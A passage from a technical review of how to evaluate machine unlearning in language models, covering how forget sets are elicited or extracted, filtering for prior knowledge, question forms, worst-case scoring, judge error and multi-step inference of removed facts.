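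Kim and colleagues also measured how many of the elicited triples were wrong, which these figures don't show. They used 20 TOFU authors and the 400 questions and answers used to teach the model about them. Recall is the share of the 400 known items that appear on the elicited list. Precision is the share of the elicited list that matches a known item.

| List | Items | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
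| Plain request for questions and answers | 392 | 17.7% | 9.4% |
| Method based on RWKU's prompts | 4,000 | 15.8% | 25.8% |
| Triples without follow-up questions | 634 | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| Triples with follow-up questions | 757 | 37.5% | 22.7% |
| Same list after verification | 300 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The longest list had the lowest recall. Many of its questions needed essay-length answers, such as one about how an author's writing style had evolved, and adding more questions like these wouldn't recover a fact such as a parent's profession.

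Verification cut the list from 757 items to 300 and nearly doubled its precision. The percentages imply that verification removed about 414 items that matched no known fact and 43 that matched one. The slight rise in recall must be noise, because deleting items can't add facts. GPT-4o judged matches using only the three most similar items for each known fact, so a shorter list may have made some matches easier to find.

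Even after verification, 57% of the list matched nothing in the benchmark. Since the authors are fictional, unmatched items suggest that the model made things up, but 57% is probably an overestimate because GPT-4o also rejected some correct items. For example, one benchmark answer gives an author's full name and states that he was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The elicited list had the city and the country as separate items, and GPT-4o accepted neither as a match.

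The same strictness lowers recall. Kim and colleagues found that for more than half of the missed answers, at least one part was on the list. Counting those answers as covered would raise recall from 38% to about 69%, close to Shah and colleagues' 65.9% under a similarly generous rule. But some of these parts are nearly useless. For example, the elicited question about Dhaka asks where the author "is located", not where he was born.

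The figure therefore depends on how much of an answer has to match, but even 69% is low for this model. It had learned the 400 answers in fine-tuning and could give almost any of them when asked, yet it left out many of the facts when it had to list them unprompted. A model would presumably be even less likely to list a fact that it had read a few times in pretraining.

### What happens when a model forgets things it never knew

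An invented item can damage the model if it is in the forget set, though in a test it only wastes a question. Kim and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors and held back five more about each. They then ran gradient ascent on five of the ten facts. In a second run, they added the five held-back facts. The table gives the average probability of the right answer after 60 steps.

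| Facts | Before | Learned facts only | With never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and on the forget list | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left off the list | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The extra items hardly improved forgetting of the targeted facts, but they made the model's confidence about other authors fall much further. This was already true after 36 steps, when the two runs had forgotten the targeted facts to a similar degree. The probability for those facts was then 0.442 without the extra items and 0.410 with them, while for other authors it was 0.749 without them and 0.485 with them.

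The damage looks smaller in the model's actual answers. By the end, the ROUGE-L score for other authors was 0.640 in the first run and 0.609 in the second. The model assigned much lower probability to the retained answers than before but could still produce them almost as well.

To explain the damage, Kim and colleagues compare gradients, the directions of weight change that raise the loss on a set of facts fastest. Let $g_K$ be the gradient for the known items on the list, $g_N$ for the never-learned items and $g_r$ for the retain set. If $K$ and $N$ are the two groups of items and $F$ is the whole list, one step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the retain set by approximately

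$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta\left(\frac{|K|}{|F|}\,g_K\cdot g_r + \frac{|N|}{|F|}\,g_N\cdot g_r\right)$$

Each product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. The second product was much larger than the first. Gradient ascent has something specific to remove when the model has learned a fact, but otherwise lowering the probability of the answer mostly changes what it shares with other answers, such as ordinary wording.

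The second row of the table shows what happened to facts left off the list. After the first run, in which the model forgot five facts about each author, the unlisted facts about those authors had fallen to 0.624, barely further than facts about other authors.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort MAGE's questions about famous people into correct and incorrect ones, then made forget sets with anything from 0% to 100% correct items. The results of gradient ascent barely changed across these sets, which seems to contradict the idea that invented items do harm.

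The two findings are compatible, because a false statement isn't always unfamiliar to the model. MAGE's items came from entities that appeared repeatedly in the model's output, while Kim and colleagues' extra facts were new to it. MAGE's format also matters because every answer in its forget set is the target's name, as in "Which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014?", and training lowers only the answer's probability. The model therefore learns not to output "Taylor Swift" whether or not the question is accurate.

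Verification also had mixed effects on the final models in Kim and colleagues' main experiment. With gradient ascent, it raised the average probability of retained answers from 0.589 to 0.621 and left forgetting about the same. With gradient difference, it lowered the probability of retained answers from 0.892 to 0.781. With NPO, it raised that probability from 0.499 to 0.681, but it also raised the probability of the answers to be forgotten from 0.359 to 0.443.

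Under gradient ascent, unlearning with the benchmark's own 400 items, all of which the model knew, did more damage than unlearning with the verified list. It cut the retained probability to 0.331, with only slightly more forgetting. Including facts the model never learned can clearly cause harm, but removing them doesn't guarantee a better result. The number, length and wording of the items probably matter too.

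### What relevance and diversity scores measure

MAGE keeps an entity if it appears in at least two of ten answers about a famous person, or three of ten about a TOFU author. It then follows random paths through the graph, favouring links that came up often and entities it has visited less. This gives more weight to what the model recalls readily.

The filter removes inventions that appear only once, but it also removes true facts that the model seldom mentions. A true fact with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten answers, but only about a 9% chance of appearing at least twice. A higher threshold would remove more inventions, but also more of these rare facts.

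To check relevance, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared MAGE's entities with those in ELUDe, a forget set that other researchers made from Wikipedia. The 50 most frequent entities in each overlapped little, but the overall frequencies had a similarity of 0.86 out of 1. They take this as evidence that MAGE reflects what the model memorised. It mainly shows that MAGE emphasises the same entities as Wikipedia, which is reassuring when the facts to be forgotten are about celebrities but isn't evidence about specialised facts.

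They also compared MAGE's output with TOFU's author profiles. MAGE recovered birthplaces, birth years, genres, awards and some books, but missed gender and the parents' jobs. DirectQA, a simpler method in which the model writes its own questions and keeps the answers it can confirm, found the parents' jobs but missed the birth years, awards and books. The comparison used a forget set of only two authors, but the gap in MAGE's list is easy to explain, because MAGE searches for entities and a job like "florist" isn't one. MAGE would miss many technical details for the same reason, such as the 80 °C limit in the manual for the fictional Corvane 40 pump.

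In BiForget, Xu, Du and colleagues measure relevance by converting passages into points that represent their meaning, then finding the distance between the centre of the closest points and the domain's keyword on a simplified map. Their diversity score is based on how far apart the passages are. For Harry Potter, BiForget's set was about half as long as the text of the books, with a distance of 14.94 compared with 36.44 and a diversity of 0.58 compared with 0.53.

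BiForget's text gets a higher score for relevance to Harry Potter than the Harry Potter books do. Text scores higher when it stays close to the name of the subject. A passage about a minor character's aunt may never mention Harry and would score badly, although a test of rare facts needs exactly that sort of detail.

The diversity score has a similar weakness, and so does BiForget's stopping rule, which ends the search when a new batch changes the set's variety by less than 0.001. Such measures rate two sentences that give different seal materials for two pumps as almost identical in meaning, so the search could stop with hundreds of these facts still unlisted.

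BiForget also works less well on subjects where the model is less accurate to begin with. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 71.1% of WMDP's biology questions and 47.2% of its cybersecurity questions. With RMU, BiForget's text reduced the biology score to 26.5%, slightly below the 28.4% achieved with WMDP's official documents. On cybersecurity, BiForget's text did slightly worse than the official documents, reducing the score to 28.6% compared with 26.3%. With another method, ELM, the cybersecurity gap was wider, at 33.9% compared with 27.1%. Xu, Du and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which they say produces a less faithful forget set.

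Kim and colleagues' recall and precision are more informative because they count individual facts. Each item on their list is a question and answer about a single fact, which GPT-4o wrote from the target model's claims. A tester can therefore compare the list with a known one item by item. This requires someone to have the known list already, so Kim and colleagues measured both on invented authors.

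### When to use documents, elicitation or both

When an unlearning request concerns particular texts, it is better to list facts from the documents than to question the model. Questioning can't show where the model learned a fact, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so a publisher couldn't use it to establish which facts came from one book. A document such as a manual also contains details that the model might never mention when questioned, and a tester can check each extracted fact against the text.

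Elicitation is more useful when the request names a person and nobody can search the training data. The person's own list of facts is a good supplement because it can include facts missing from the model's answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues also favor elicitation in this case because asking people to upload everything they want removed creates a new risk of leaks, and a dishonest request could include someone else's data. But the elicited list may also contain private information, so the company still has to protect it.

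For a specialised field, facts need to be collected both from documents and by questioning the model. The Corvane 40's manual would supply the seal material and the temperature limit. Questioning the model might reveal a common fault that owners had discussed on a forum but the manufacturer never documented. Comparing the two lists can also help estimate how many facts both missed.

Elicitation alone would be a poor choice for such a field. Shah and colleagues admit that models struggle to answer consistently about expert or rarely mentioned knowledge, including the kind that WMDP tests. They call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem because their test relies on elicitation to expose surviving knowledge, and elicitation works badly for some kinds of knowledge.

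Testers should check elicited facts against documents where they can and label those they can't confirm. An unconfirmed item may still belong in the forget set. If a model's answers repeatedly accuse a real person of a crime that never happened, the person will want the accusation removed whether or not it came from the training data. An item that most of the model's answers contradict is a worse candidate, because removing it achieves little and may damage other knowledge.

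The forget set and the test should also come from separate lists. If a tester elicits 300 facts from the model, has it unlearn them and then asks about the same 300, any fact the model didn't mention at first will be missing from both the forget set and the test. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, unlearning weakened the model's knowledge of the facts left off the list only about as much as its knowledge of facts about other authors.

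## Checking prior knowledge and writing the test questions

A list of facts, whether it comes from documents or from the model's own answers, will include some that the model never learned. If these facts stay in the test, every unlearning method gets credit for removing them, even one that does nothing.

The Less Prominent Facts dataset (LPF), from *Unlearning That Lasts*, has 100 forget questions about five historical events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 wrote candidate questions and answers, and the researchers checked each one against Wikipedia and other public sources. The events are less famous than RWKU's celebrities, but they are still encyclopaedia subjects.

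Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct could answer 76 of the 100 questions, even with many attempts at each. A method that left the model untouched would therefore seem to have removed 24% of the facts. After unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the model could still answer 32, which looks like 68% forgetting. Let $K$ be the share of facts the model could state before unlearning and $S$ the share it can state afterwards. If it has gained no new answers, the share of known facts that unlearning removed is

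$$\frac{K-S}{K}$$

For SimNPO this is 44 out of 76, or 58%. For RMU, which left 12 answers, the correction lowers the figure only from 88% to 84%. The error is largest for weak methods and for facts that the model mostly doesn't know. Llama 8B scored about 0.05 on UNLamb's least popular facts before fine-tuning. On a test like that, doing nothing would look like 95% forgetting, and the best and worst methods would score within about five points of each other.

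### How strict should the filter be?

The simplest way to filter facts is to ask the model each question once and keep the fact if it answers correctly, as Jin and colleagues did for RWKU. A stricter way is to repeat the question and keep the fact only if the model answers correctly most or all of the time. Testers can also use the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They first calibrate this measure by checking, on other questions, how often the model is right at each level of probability.

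Repeating each question helps rule out lucky guesses, but it also excludes facts that the model recalls only some of the time. The table gives the chance that a fact passes each filter, assuming attempts are independent.

| Chance of a right answer per attempt | One attempt | At least one of five | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 99% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
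| 10% | 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |

If the model recalls a fact one time in ten, someone who keeps asking will eventually get it, but the strictest filter almost always removes it. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap between storing a fact and recalling it is widest for rare facts. A strict filter therefore removes many of the facts that a test of specialised knowledge should cover.

In LPF, asking each question in many ways raised the original model's score by 31 points, from about 45 to 76 (the paper has "31%", which seems to mean percentage points). This suggests that a filter that asked each question only once would have thrown out about 31 of every 100 facts even though the model could state them when asked differently.

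A loose filter lets in lucky guesses, and counting right answers can't distinguish them from recalled facts. For example, nitrile rubber is a very common material for pump seals, so a model that has never read the manual for the Corvane 40, the fictional pump from earlier, might guess the seal material correctly one time in ten. That guess passes every filter in the table at the same rate as a fact the model recalls one time in ten.

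To check what the model had learned, *Unlearning That Lasts* measured the average log-probability of each token in the right answers. This was −0.52 for 100 questions about four of RWKU's celebrities and −1.78 for LPF, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 59% and 17%. The paper concludes that LPF covers less prominent knowledge from pretraining. But this measure has a similar weakness, because answers the model had never learned would also have low probabilities, and an average over the whole dataset doesn't show whether the model had learned any particular fact. The 76 correct answers are better evidence that it had learned most of the facts.

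A tester could separate knowledge from guessing by asking the same question about pumps that Hestrel never made. Let $q$ be the question about the Corvane 40, $q_1$ to $q_n$ the same question about $n$ invented pumps, and $a$ the right answer. The score

$$s = \log P_0(a\mid q) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_0(a\mid q_i)$$

is high only if naming the real pump makes "nitrile rubber" more likely. The tester keeps the fact if $s$ is above a threshold $t$. Scoring further invented pumps in the same way shows how often a fact the model can't know would pass. The tester should add up the probabilities of synonyms such as "NBR", or a known answer may look unlikely simply because the model has several names for it.

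Suppose a list has 1,000 facts, and the model knows 100 of them. A threshold that passes 60% of the known facts and 5% of the others keeps 60 known facts and 45 unknown ones, so 43% of the resulting test is useless. A stricter threshold that passes 40% and 1% keeps 40 known facts and 9 unknown ones. This reduces the useless share to 18%, but the test now leaves out 60 of the 100 facts it should cover.

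The best threshold depends on what the list is for. Kim and colleagues found that including never-learned facts in a forget set can damage the model's other knowledge, which is a reason for a stricter threshold there. In a test, such facts only dilute the score, and the tester can partly correct for this, so a more lenient threshold makes sense. The tester should then report separate results for facts the model answered reliably before unlearning, facts it answered occasionally, and facts it produced only when given the surrounding text.

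### What each form of question detects

An unlearned model may have lost a fact, or only its usual response to a particular kind of question. Evaluators can find out which by asking for the same fact in several forms.

| Form | Example | What a right answer reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "What material is the Corvane 40's shaft seal?" | The model still states the fact on request | Easiest form for a method to suppress |
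| Reworded | "What do engineers use to seal the Corvane 40's shaft?" | Unlearning affected only the trained wording | The pump's name is still there to trigger suppression |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "The Corvane 40's shaft seal is ___." | Unlearning affected questions but not statements | The sentence may narrow down the answer |
| Reversed | "Which Hestrel pump has a nitrile rubber shaft seal?" | The model can still get from the detail to the pump | Partial knowledge may be enough |
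| Indirect | The direct question, with a description of the pump instead of its name | Suppression depended on the name | The model must also know what the description refers to |
| Multiple choice | The direct question with four materials to choose from | The model recognises an answer that it may not be able to produce | Guessing succeeds 25% of the time |

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SUITE that uses all of these forms except multiple choice. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts for each topic, five general and 20 specific. ChatGPT and the researchers then checked the facts.

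Each fact has a direct, a reversed and an indirect question, and each question has ten rewordings and five fill-in-the-blank versions, for a total of 45 variants per fact. The researchers ask each variant both on its own and after three answered questions from the retain set, which encourage the model to answer rather than refuse. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the replies reveals it.

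Because the training data contains only direct and reversed questions, the indirect ones test whether forgetting extends to a question form that is absent from training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so a method can't succeed by fitting one model's phrasing.

Peleg and colleagues first trained several methods on direct questions alone, as LPF mostly does, to see what a simpler test would miss. The table gives the percentage of the 25 Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed, so each fact counts for four percentage points.

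| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 92% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. JensUn, from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to reply "No idea", and JensUn++, a new version, trains it to refuse in a full sentence. The two papers share three authors, who therefore have an interest in how these methods perform.

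RMU looks better than NPO and PDU on direct questions, with only one surviving fact. But 20 facts survive when the questions are indirect, and all 25 survive when they are reversed. The researchers found a likely reason when they asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which company makes the car of that name. The RMU model replied with gibberish to all ten, but gave plausible answers when they wrote "challenger" with a small c. RMU had apparently learned to react to the capitalised word, so a question that described the disaster without naming it didn't trigger the reaction.

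The reversed scores need more caution. "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" includes the detail and requires only the shuttle's name, so anyone who has heard of the disaster can answer it. The original model answered reversed questions for all 25 facts but could supply only 23 of the details itself. Across all four topics, it answered 91% of the reversed questions and 74% of the direct or indirect ones. NPO's 92% therefore means that the model could still name the Challenger, which is much less than knowing 23 details about its loss. RMU's 80% is more worrying because the model had to supply the details.

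Adding reversed questions and a more varied retain set to the training data cut NPO's score on reversed questions from 92% to 0%. Since the answer to all of these questions is the topic itself, a method may only have to stop the model from saying "Challenger". After RMU, the model still revealed 68% of the facts when asked direct or indirect questions and 96% when asked reversed ones. The other methods improved considerably, but the researchers also chose the methods' settings using this topic, so the scores probably make them look a little better than they are.

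When Peleg and colleagues added adversarial prompts (French and Spanish translations, role-play and other jailbreaks), the share of revealed facts rose by at most two percentage points in any run that unlearned the four topics one after another. For these models, which had three to nine billion parameters, a tester would have gained more by writing indirect questions than by collecting jailbreaks.

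A model that refuses to answer appears to have forgotten a fact whatever form the question takes, and Krishnan and colleagues found that a model can learn to refuse while keeping almost all of its knowledge. JensUn++'s low score is therefore good evidence that the model won't state the facts, but weak evidence that it no longer stores them.

### Questions that should still work

SUITE also uses retain questions to check what other knowledge a method has damaged. Some have the same form as a forget question but ask about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others share a word with the topic or ask about general knowledge. Another group moves away from the topic in 16 steps, starting with other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year it first flew.

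Training with gradient difference on direct questions alone cut the model's score on questions with a similar form from 36% to 6%. All six methods did badly on other facts about the shuttle, lowering the score from 44% to 16% or less. If the model fails to answer a "how many seconds" question, a test of forgetting would count that as a success, although the model may have stopped answering any question of that kind.

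The correction for prior knowledge also applies to the retain questions. The original model answered only 51% of them correctly, so the rest could not reveal any damage. After gradient difference, the score fell by 27 points to 24%, a loss of more than half of what the model could originally answer.

Peleg and colleagues count a forget fact as known if even one reply reveals it, but they average the retain scores over all the questions. This difference is reasonable because one leak matters when someone has demanded deletion, whereas failing one question doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact.

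### Counting one leak as a failure

This way of scoring forget questions is called worst-case scoring. If each of $n$ independent variants reveals a fact with probability $r$, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With 15 variants and $r = 0.1$, the worst-case test would find the fact with probability $1-0.9^{15}$, or 79%, compared with 10% for a test with one question.

In practice, variants of a question are far from independent. *Unlearning That Lasts* asked the original Llama each LPF question in 15 rewordings, then asked the rewordings again after three answered retain questions. The first round revealed 71 facts and the second 72. Together they revealed 76, compared with about 92 if the rounds had been independent, so the second round mostly revealed the same facts as the first.

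Adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints, such as the first few letters of the answer, revealed only one more fact after NPO and none for the original model or the other methods. But indirect questions revealed 19 more of the 25 Challenger facts after RMU. Once a test has a dozen or so rewordings, a new form of question is probably more useful than another rewording.

Worst-case scoring can also change which method looks best. The published comparison of rankings uses RWKU, where gradient difference came first on direct questions with 1.6, just ahead of JensUn with 1.8, under ROUGE with one question per fact. When a language model judged the replies under worst-case scoring, JensUn came first with 6.1% and gradient difference second with 22.1%. On LPF, worst-case scoring raised scores after unlearning by up to 43 points, with the largest increase for RMU.

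The only other change in the ranking of the six methods was on fill-in-the-blank questions. NPO had tied with another method, DPO, at 22.5, but then fell behind, with 55.4% to DPO's 48.2%. The comparison changed both the scoring and the number of wordings, so it can't show how much each contributed. RMU's position on the Challenger facts changed much more, because of the form of the questions.

### Lucky guesses and lenient judges

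The same formula shows how repeated attempts can make a lucky guess look like retained knowledge. If a model that has lost a fact guesses right 2% of the time, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 15 independent attempts, and a 60% chance in 45. On a four-option question, 15 independent guesses include a right one 99% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are even easier to guess, and *Unlearning That Lasts* found quite a few of them in TOFU.

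Testers who use multiple choice should compare the average score with chance rather than count any right answer as a leak. For open questions, they can run a full set of questions about facts the model can't know. If 10% of those facts count as "known", a similar score after unlearning may reflect only guessing.

A judge that accepts wrong answers causes the same problem. Scoring by word overlap can do this, and it can also reject right answers. ROUGE gives "Of France, Paris is the capital" a score of only 0.17 against the reference answer "The capital of France is Paris". A language model can recognise that answer as right, but it still needs a standard for how exact an answer must be. In one SUITE question, the reference answer for the Challenger's launch pad is "Launch Complex 39", and the original model replied "Pad 39B", a pad within that complex. A strict judge would reject this answer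 and miss surviving knowledge.

*Unlearning That Lasts* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge. Six people checked the judge's verdicts on 360 replies and agreed closely with them. But even if they had found no errors, the judge's true error rate could still be about 0.8%. If the judge wrongly accepted that share of replies, and its errors were independent, 30 replies about a forgotten fact would have a 22% chance of including at least one false leak.

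The results suggest that false leaks were much rarer than this. After JensUn, the judge found no right answers in about 3,000 replies to the LPF questions. But most of those replies were presumably refusals or repeated words, which are easy to reject. Methods that leave the model fluent produce more plausible but wrong dates, which are harder to judge.

Peleg and colleagues switched to a different judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. For its verdicts on forget and retain questions, they relied on the earlier human check of Gemini, which doesn't establish how accurate Qwen is. In their own study, Qwen disagreed with people about whether a reply was gibberish in only 4 of 278 cases. Whichever judge a tester uses, the most useful check is to read every reply that determines whether the result is "forgotten" or "known". Such replies are rarely numerous when unlearning has mostly worked.

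### New wordings and a reference model

Comparison with a reference model can also mislead if the test repeats the wording used in unlearning. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models eight invented facts, four to forget and four to retain. They trained a reference model on the same material without the four facts to forget. They did this for nine models with five random seeds each, and produced 820 unlearned models in all.

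Yang and Yeung first compared the unlearned models' predictions with the reference model's on the wordings used in training and unlearning, and selected the models that matched well enough to count as adequate. They then measured the probability these models assigned to the supposedly forgotten answers under new wordings. For comparison, they used invented facts of the same kind that none of the models had been trained on.

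The model's loss was 2.82 nats lower on the forgotten facts than on the never-learned ones. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a lower loss means that the model assigns the answer a higher probability. The answer to a forgotten fact is therefore about $e^{2.82}$, or 17, times as likely as it would be if the model had never learned the fact, with an uncertainty range of 12 to 24 times. If the figure is an average per token, the difference is greater for an answer of several tokens.

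A forgotten answer can be seventeen times as likely as a never-learned one and still be unlikely. If the never-learned answer has a probability of 0.1%, the forgotten one has 1.7%, and an ordinary user would seldom see it. The result is strong evidence that the models had kept traces of the facts, but it doesn't show that they would state them.

Yang and Yeung rejected 77–87% of the models produced by unlearning methods that train on particular wordings, including gradient ascent and NPO, because the models still recalled the facts when the wording changed. Methods that work directly on the weights, such as subtracting the change caused by learning the forget set, carried over better to new wordings but did more damage to the facts the models were meant to keep. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and had only just learned the facts, so these percentages may not apply to knowledge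 from pretraining.

The never-learned facts are useful beyond this experiment because they show how the model under test responds to facts it doesn't know. But a tester needs enough of them. Yang and Yeung ranked four forgotten facts together with four never-learned ones and checked whether the forgotten ones were suspiciously easy for the model. There are only $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ possible arrangements, so even the most extreme result has a 1 in 70 (1.4%) probability of occurring by chance. To reject any of the 20 unlearned models they compared at once, they needed a probability below 0.25%, so this test could not have rejected a model however much it remembered.

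With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models. The extra facts add almost no work, since they aren't used in training. As a check, the researchers ran the test on the models before unlearning, which it rejected in all 45 sets, and on the reference models, which it accepted in 44.

Passing this test is still weak evidence of forgetting. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent. The researchers also made a fake unlearned model by leaving the weights unchanged and lowering the scores of the tokens in the forgotten answers. This model kept all its knowledge but still passed in 28 of the 45 sets.

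The never-learned facts also have to be as easy to guess as the real ones. When Yang and Yeung applied their test to TOFU, it rejected every unlearned model. The reference model had never seen the forgotten authors, but its loss on facts about them was only about 0.5 to 2 because it could infer much of each answer from the style of the other answers. The loss on the newly written comparison questions was about 8. Even perfect unlearning could not have closed that gap. For the Corvane 40, a fair comparison would use other pumps of the same type, with seal materials that are just as common.

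## Testing the facts connected to the target

A model can fail every question about a removed fact and still know enough to infer it. For example, it could use what it knows about the nitrile rubber seal in the Corvane 40, the fictional pump, to infer that the pump can't handle toluene.

A tester can use a knowledge graph to find the chains of facts that lead back to a target and to check whether unlearning damaged other facts nearby. Testers need both checks because a method that damages all the facts around the target also breaks the chains that lead back to it.

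### Inferring a target from what remains

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, took their facts from YAGO3-10, a graph built mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, with over a million triples and 123,182 entities. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they chose 200 facts the model had learned and made it unlearn them.

For each target, they then mapped the surrounding facts that the unlearned model still accepted. A program lists the entities within three links of the target's subject in YAGO3-10 and asks the model whether each possible relation holds. The model can answer yes, no or unknown. The program repeats this from each entity the model has confirmed a link to, up to a path length of three. It then discards every fact that isn't on a path from the target's subject to its object.

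To measure confidence, the researchers turn the probabilities of the three answers into an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$H$ is 0 when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. A fact stays on the map if "yes" is the most likely answer and $H$ is at most 1. This can include facts to which the model assigns only a 50% probability. Llama's raw probabilities differed greatly from its accuracy, so the researchers first rescaled them, which cut the average mismatch from 0.475 to 0.031.

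A stronger model, o4-mini, then acts as judge, using the remaining facts and their entropies to rate from 0 to 5 how well the facts support the target. Its instructions forbid outside knowledge, and a score of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target. To check the judge, Wei and colleagues hid some of the facts for 50 targets and had three PhD students rate the same material. The students' ratings correlated strongly with the judge's.

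One target fact was that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. The table shows which statements the model still accepted after unlearning. The probabilities were calculated from the entropies.

| Fact | Entropy | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (Bridgewater, located in, Somerset County) | 1.477 | Too uncertain to keep |
| (Bridgewater, has neighbour, Bernardsville) | 0.389 | 92–94% |
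| (Bernardsville, located in, Somerset County) | 0.757 | 78–85% |

If the two remaining facts are independent, the model's confidence in both together is still about 72–80%, even though its answer to a direct question would suggest that it had forgotten the target. Anyone who assumes that neighbouring towns are usually in the same county can guess the target from these two facts. The guess is likely to be right but not certain, because the assumption often fails near a county border.

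### How large is the gap?

Let $G_e$ be the map for target $e$ before unlearning, $G'_e$ the map after it, and $f$ the judge's rating. The effectiveness score is the average of

$$\frac{f(G_e, e) - f(G'_e, e)}{f(G_e, e)}$$

over all 200 targets. For comparison, Wei and colleagues calculate the same score when the judge sees only the target fact and the model's confidence in it.

The 40 runs covered every combination of five unlearning methods, the two models, two ways of training (all the weights or a small added set), and two ways of presenting the facts (as sentences or as questions). In every run, the score was lower when the test included connected facts, averaging 0.24 compared with 0.34 for the target alone.

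The researchers emphasise the relative drop, which exceeded 30% in more than half of the runs. This makes some tiny differences look large. In one run the score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, and the method had hardly removed anything to begin with.

Only two of the 40 runs scored above 0.5 on the direct measure while leaving at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Of these, NPO on Llama fell from a score of 0.69 to 0.59 when the judge saw the connected facts, and a form of gradient difference on Qwen fell from 0.70 to 0.53. These are the most informative comparisons, and they suggest that direct questioning overstated forgetting by 0.10 to 0.17.

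Some of this gap comes from near-synonyms rather than inference. In one published example, the model no longer accepts that Alexander Morten plays for Wanderers F.C. but still accepts that he works at Wanderers F.C. Testing with a paraphrased question would also have revealed this. The map can also include the target itself, in which case the score mixes direct knowledge with inference.

Other inferences are weak. One target fact is that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The researchers count it as recoverable because the model still retains the claim that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, which owns the building. But a firm can be known for a company without having designed that company's building.

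The model may also accept facts that are false. In another example, the students rated a chain 4 that placed Mecklenburg County in the town of Pineville and Pineville in Iredell County. Pineville is actually in Mecklenburg County. The judge rated the chain 1, which Wei and colleagues count as missing a path. The students and the judge both had to treat the listed facts as true, so agreement between them doesn't show that an attacker would reach the right answer.

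A useful control would be to have the judge rate false targets, such as the claim that Bridgewater is in a neighbouring county. If these often scored 3 or more, the map would give an attacker little help in choosing between counties.

### Asking questions with several steps

In this procedure, the unlearned model supplies the facts and another model does the reasoning. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) instead asks the unlearned model questions that need more than one fact, and scores the replies by word overlap without a judge. If the forgotten fact is who directed a film, a two-step question might ask which country the film's director is a citizen of. The forgotten fact is then an intermediate step, whereas in the Bridgewater example it was the conclusion.

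The benchmark has 1,614 forget probes, of which 388 take two steps and 122 take three. The facts come from Wikidata and the common-sense collection ConceptNet. The multi-step results cover only Wikidata because ConceptNet relations such as "used for" have too many valid answers to chain reliably.

The published scores count everything the model gets wrong, including what it got wrong before unlearning. This matters a lot for Mistral-7B, which originally scored only 0.42 out of 1 on the multi-step questions. The table therefore shows how much of the original score each method removed in the question-and-answer format. NEDS, a new method from Dahal and colleagues, adds training on neighbouring facts to NPO.

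| Model and method | Direct | Reversed | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 17% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 61% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, NEDS | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent | 98% | −7% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, NPO | 99% | 58% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, NEDS | 100% | 31% | 100% |

Gradient ascent on Mistral shows the clearest leakage. It removed almost all the knowledge that direct questions could detect, but only about half of what multi-step questions could detect. NPO left much more knowledge that multi-step questions could detect in Llama than in Mistral, so a method's leakage can depend heavily on the model.

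The perfect multi-step scores for NEDS look suspicious. Every chain in the benchmark ends in a country, a city or a language, so a model that had never learned who directed a film could still guess "United States" and often be right. After NEDS, the model answered none of these questions correctly, which is worse than expected from a model that only lacked the facts. This suggests that the method disrupted the model's answers more broadly.

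Other results for NEDS don't fit its perfect scores either. After unlearning, Llama still gave the supposedly forgotten answers an average token probability of 0.786, down from 0.943. In a separate robustness check on the same model, NEDS scored 0.062 on direct questions and 0.223 on multi-step ones, compared with 1.000 for both in the main results. These figures would not match even if the scale were reversed in the check.

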